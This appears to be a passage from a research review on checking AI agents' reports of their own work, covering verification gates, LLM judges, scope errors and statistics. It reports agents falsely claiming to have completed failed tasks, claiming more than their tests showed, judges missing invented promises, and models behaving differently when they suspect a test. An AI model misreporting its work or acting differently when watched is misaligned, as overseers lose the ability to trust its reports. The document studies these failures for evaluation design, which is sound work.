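The table gives approximate values for some of these systems, counting a failure to decide as a rejection. For COVER, "defective" means that the rule needed judgment.

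| Gate | Defective work accepted (α) | Correct work not accepted (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Sauron, personal assistant | 3% | 2% |
| VeriCUA, phone tasks | 8% | 12% |
| VeriCUA, desktop tasks | 14% | 29% |
| Final check on retail tasks | 39% | 17% |
| Final check on airline tasks | 39% | 41% |
| COVER, credit agent's rules | 13% | 65% |

The tasks differ too much for the table to rank the systems. The retail and airline figures come from *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026). On retail tasks, the final check rejected 83 of 137 defective results and 16 of 92 correct ones. It cut the share of runs that ended in a false claim of completion from 57% to 21%. The airline trial had only 17 correct results, so its β of 41% is very uncertain.

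On desktop tasks, VeriCUA accepted 13.9% of failed runs, compared with 25.9% for checking programs that a model wrote for each task. It also accepted fewer of the successful runs, 71.3% compared with 78.1%, partly because it declined to decide 22% of all runs. *FinVerify* (2026), a gate for financial agents, also abstains when a required check can't finish, and it rejects a claim only when a deterministic check proves a violation. Abstaining avoids calling correct work wrong, but somebody still has to examine the undecided work.

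Many wrongful rejections come from reading a requirement too literally. Sauron marked 44 requirements as unmet when people considered them met, and 34 of those verdicts depended on exact wording or a single clause. In one, a report gave a billing date as "May 22" when the requirement said May 22, 2026. Agent-as-a-Verifier rejected a correct video program because the task named three permitted Python libraries and the program also used sys, which is built into Python. Switching to the stronger model didn't change that verdict.

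The harm depends on how people use the verdict. A developer who reads "the report omits the year" can dismiss the objection in seconds. If the verdict serves as a reward in training, nobody reads the reason, and training penalizes the model for a correct answer. Sauron adds to this risk by marking a requirement "unmet" when it runs out of its search budget, which happened in only two of the 44 cases. It attaches a note that the evidence is missing, but a training program that reads only the verdict would ignore the note.

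## Measuring scope errors separately from other errors

An accuracy score counts correct answers, so it detects only errors that change the answer. Suppose a record shows that a budgeting program's export passed its row-count test with 250 rows. An agent reporting this result can misstate the facts, claim more than the test checked, or do both.

| | Within scope | Scope exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| Facts right | "The row-count test passed with 250 rows." | "The row-count test passed with 250 rows, so the export works." |
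| Facts wrong | "The row-count test passed with 520 rows." | "The row-count test passed with 520 rows, so the export works." |

A benchmark that checks whether the test passed would mark all four reports correct. Checking whether the export works doesn't help, because if the export works, the two reports on the right are correct but lack the evidence for their answer. Measuring scope errors therefore requires separate grades for facts and scope. Luo and colleagues replayed finished solutions and graded the work and its checks, and Smyth and colleagues compared claims of a full review with the transcript, but neither study graded facts and scope separately.

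### How models read test records

Gao graded scope errors separately from other errors in two experiments where models read saved test records. One experiment used records of 16 checks and varied whether the record was complete and whether the model also saw the bug description. Two models produced 128 outputs in total. Of these, 122 included a verdict, and every verdict was correct.

Only 95 of the 128 outputs reported the facts correctly and kept the claim within scope. Sixteen misreported a fact, and 11 had the facts right but claimed more than the record supported. A benchmark that scored only the verdicts would have missed all 27 errors.

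There may be more than 11 scope errors, because the 16 outputs with wrong facts may also have exceeded the scope. The total could be from 11 to 27. The rate is clearest among the 106 outputs with correct facts, of which 11, or about 10%, exceeded the scope. This rate is imprecise because each of the 16 checks appears eight times.

In the other experiment, models read records of 25 checks from 13 tasks. Under one set of instructions, Qwen3 reported the facts correctly in 40 of 50 responses. It gave the correct verdict in 32 of those 40 and wrongly declined to give one in the other eight. The second model, Qwen2.5, got too few facts right for a similar comparison to mean much.

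### Scoring undue caution

Those eight responses would lose no points on a test that penalised only overstatement, and an agent could get a perfect score by answering "unknown" every time. So the test also has to count how often an agent withholds a claim that the evidence supports.

*CodeActionBench* (2026), which tests agents that control a robot by writing code, reports both kinds of error. An agent running on Astra correctly reported success in 98.2% of its successful attempts and falsely claimed it in 15.0% of its failed ones. The figures for one of two agents running on Opus were 97.3% and 34.2%. This agent recognised success almost as reliably as the Astra agent, but was more than twice as likely to claim success after failing. Each agent made only 75 attempts, so the rates are rough. Some attempts ran out of budget before the agent made a claim, and *CodeActionBench* recommends counting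 those separately from wrong claims.

A model may not answer "unknown" even when that option is available. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines LLM judges that return a definite verdict when the correct one is "insufficient" or "conflicting". It counts the two cases separately because further searching may supply the missing evidence in the first case, while in the second the judge already has the evidence and has ignored one side of it.

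### Pairing a matching claim with a stretched one

A test that isolates scope errors can work as follows:

1. Hold the evidence fixed. Every agent reads the same saved record, so differences in how well agents search or write tests can't affect the result.
2. Write two claims about the record. One matches its scope, such as "the export kept all 250 test rows". The other stretches it, such as "the export keeps every row of any file". The claims should otherwise be as similar as possible in length, tone and facts.
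3. Establish the truth independently. Before any agent answers, somebody decides what the record supports and checks the facts against a source other than the record. Some of the stretched claims should happen to be true, so that an agent can't succeed by guessing what is true instead of reading the evidence.
4. Show the agent one claim at a time, and ask whether the record establishes it.
5. Report how many matching claims and how many stretched claims the agent accepted.

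The third step takes the most care when agents write their own claims. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) listed in advance which claims an answer could and could not make. An answer with a suitable qualification, such as calling a page number an estimate, did not count as an overclaim. Two models from different companies graded the answers and agreed on 96% of them, and a person used the lists to settle the rest.

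A test without the matching claims can make a model appear to have an ability it doesn't have. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in 300 runs of a simulated support desk and compared them with the fault-free runs they came from. A small judge based on Llama 3.1 caught 99% of the faults, but it also flagged all 100 of the fault-free runs. Mohammadi therefore scores a judge by the share of faulty runs it flags minus the share of fault-free runs it flags, which gave this judge a score of about zero.

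Even a score that includes both kinds of claim can hide an important difference. Suppose two agents each judge 100 pairs:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Matching claims accepted | 95 | 55 |
| Stretched claims accepted | 40 | 5 |
| Balanced accuracy | 77.5% | 75% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of matching claims accepted and the share of stretched claims rejected:

A: (0.95 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.775

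B: (0.55 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.75

With 100 pairs, a gap of 2.5 points could easily be due to chance. But A accepted eight times as many stretched claims as B, and B rejected nine times as many matching claims as A. As with the fact-checkers, much of the difference may come from how readily each agent accepts a claim.

The choice between A and B depends on how common stretched claims are and how much harm each error does. If 100 of 1,000 claims are stretched, A accepts 40 of them and rejects 45 good claims, while B accepts 5 and rejects 405. B prevents 35 false acceptances but adds 360 wrongful rejections, so it is better only if a false acceptance does more than about ten times as much harm as a wrongful rejection. If half the claims are stretched, B prevents 175 false acceptances and adds 200 wrongful rejections, so a false acceptance needs to do only about as much harm as a wrongful rejection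 for B to be worth choosing.

### False success and the judges that miss it

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measures a related error called false success, in which an agent claims to have completed a task but the outcome, such as the contents of a database, shows that it did not. The paper uses public records from tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, and AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in personal apps.

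| Setting | Failed runs | False successes among them |
|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, airline | 393 | 45% |
| tau2-bench, retail | 895 | 47% |
| tau2-bench, telecom | 442 | 3% |
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 75.8% |

Advani also gives the retail figure as 48%. These percentages are shares of failed runs. False successes made up only about 6% of all 9,876 tau2-bench runs. The AppWorld figure covers two agent designs that sometimes admit failure, and leaves out runs that stopped without reporting a result. The AppWorld agents used old models such as GPT-4o. The telecom rate may be low because the simulated customer can check the result independently, but Advani had only one setting of this kind and doesn't claim this is the cause.

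A false success, in which an agent reports completing a task it failed, doesn't always come from a scope error. An agent that says it has issued a refund may have misread a genuine reply from the payment tool, or it may never have called the tool. The count also leaves out successful runs, in which an agent can still claim more than it checked. The rates therefore show that false reports of completion are common among failures, but not how many resulted from scope errors.

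Advani then tested whether LLM judges could detect false success. The test used AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Five judges with five sets of instructions reached at most 0.64 on tau2-bench, and giving some of them the full task specification didn't raise the best score. On AppWorld, where the judges saw a list of the agent's actions and had to separate false successes from admitted failures, the best score was 0.54.

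The judges seem to have relied on confident language. They rated failed runs lower when the agent admitted failure than when it falsely claimed success. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 0.576 to 0.640 when Advani removed the agent's closing message.

A simple classifier trained on labelled examples scored 0.83 on new tau2-bench tasks, mostly by picking up patterns in wording. When each method flagged the 10% of runs it ranked most suspicious, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. But half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and its score fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. The classifier doesn't compare a claim with its evidence, but it can help a reviewer decide which runs to read first.

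Mohammadi's study suggests that seeing the evidence doesn't ensure that a judge uses it. A judge based on Qwen2.5 saw every step of each run and was told to check each one. It caught all 200 faults that left the agent's reply unchanged and raised no false alarms. In 50 other runs, Mohammadi had added an invented promise to the reply, such as a statement that the agent had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. The judge caught only nine of these, and eight of the nine used the same sentence about a voucher. Its instructions may partly explain the misses, and both this model and Advani's judges are old, so current judges may do better.

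LLM judges can also be too strict. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), several LLM judges assessed 292 runs by web agents that experts had already labelled. When a judge called a run successful, it was right 77% to 89% of the time, but the judges recognised only 35% to 65% of the successful runs. They saw the text of the final page without a screenshot, which may have made success harder to confirm. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) argues that passing a failed run is the more harmful mistake, because it can put a broken agent into use. A judge's overall agreement with human labels doesn't show whether it tends to pass failed runs or reject successful ones.

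### Judges that share the agent's mistake

A judge that makes the same mistake as an agent will mark the agent's wrong answer correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves as a result, especially models from the same company. Similarly, if a judge treats passing tests as proof that a program is ready to release, it won't mark a scope error when an agent does the same.

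The agent and the judge can also rely on the same misleading record. Jeffries studied a research assistant for a historical archive whose search tool returned at most 20 documents. For 1920, the tool's output began "Found 20 document(s)", although 4,772 documents matched. Jeffries wrote a false answer that the archive held exactly 20 documents for that year and showed it to three LLM judges along with the tool's output. All three accepted it. They rejected the same answer when the output included the true total and a warning that the list was incomplete.

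Across 30 such answers, the judges accepted the answer in all 90 judgments with the original wording and rejected it in all 90 with the clearer wording. Agents' unsupported claims about how much text the tool had searched also fell, from 120 out of 120 answers to nine. The clearer wording added instructions as well as the missing facts, so the experiment doesn't show how much the facts alone contributed.

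Not all of these false answers are scope errors by the agent. An agent makes a scope error when it claims "The archive holds exactly 20" based on output showing only that the tool found 20. But another tool's output stated that it had searched "the FULL text" when it had read only the first million characters. An agent that repeats this is passing on the tool's error.

Judges' verdicts also depend on the question they are asked. Jeffries gave judges 46 false answers written by agents, along with the tool's output and the facts missing from it. The judges still accepted the answers 61% of the time when asked whether the output and facts supported them, but rejected every one when asked whether it was correct. When given only the tool's output, they accepted nearly all of the answers under either question.

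Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges choose the better of two responses and measured how often they made the same mistakes. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as this number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges with ρ = 0.206 are equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right over 90% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Each comes from a different company, so choosing judges this way isn't enough to make their errors independent. The study didn't involve scope errors, for which the correlation may be higher or lower. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of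 trusted answers to measure the judges' accuracy and find the mistakes they share.

### Repeated runs counted as independent

The same formula applies when one agent attempts the same problem several times. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 programming problems and ran each problem five times. On average, a model either passed or failed a problem all five times in about 80% of cases. The typical correlation between runs of the same problem was 0.744, so five runs are worth

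5 / (1 + 4 × 0.744) ≈ 1.26

independent problems. With that correlation, running 100 pairs of claims five times each would be worth about 126 pairs, not 500.

Zhou and colleagues found that treating every run as independent made the margins of error about half as wide as they should be for predicting performance on new problems. With correct margins, the benchmark couldn't separate 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacently ranked models. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) points out that in the extreme case, where every rerun gives the same result, enough reruns can make any difference look statistically significant. Zhou and colleagues suggest running each problem two or three times to see how much the results vary, then spending the remaining budget on new problems. For paired claims, this means adding new records and keeping all the claims about one record together when calculating the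 margin of error.

### Tests that a model recognises

A well-designed set of pairs can still give a misleading rate if the agent realises it is in a test and becomes more careful. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or ordinary use. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest closed model did better than its older ones. Because the models were answering a direct question, the scores don't show how often a model doing a task considers whether it is in a test.

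Evidence on whether suspecting a test changes models' behaviour is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since the two groups of episodes could differ in other ways. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which reasoning about being in a test made models less likely to take covert actions, and others in which such reasoning had little effect on benchmark results.

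An agent that suspects it is being tested with paired claims might accept fewer claims of both kinds. It would then look like agent B in the test even though it behaves like agent A in real work. Placing the claims in ordinary tasks, with only one claim from each pair in a session, would make the test harder to recognise.
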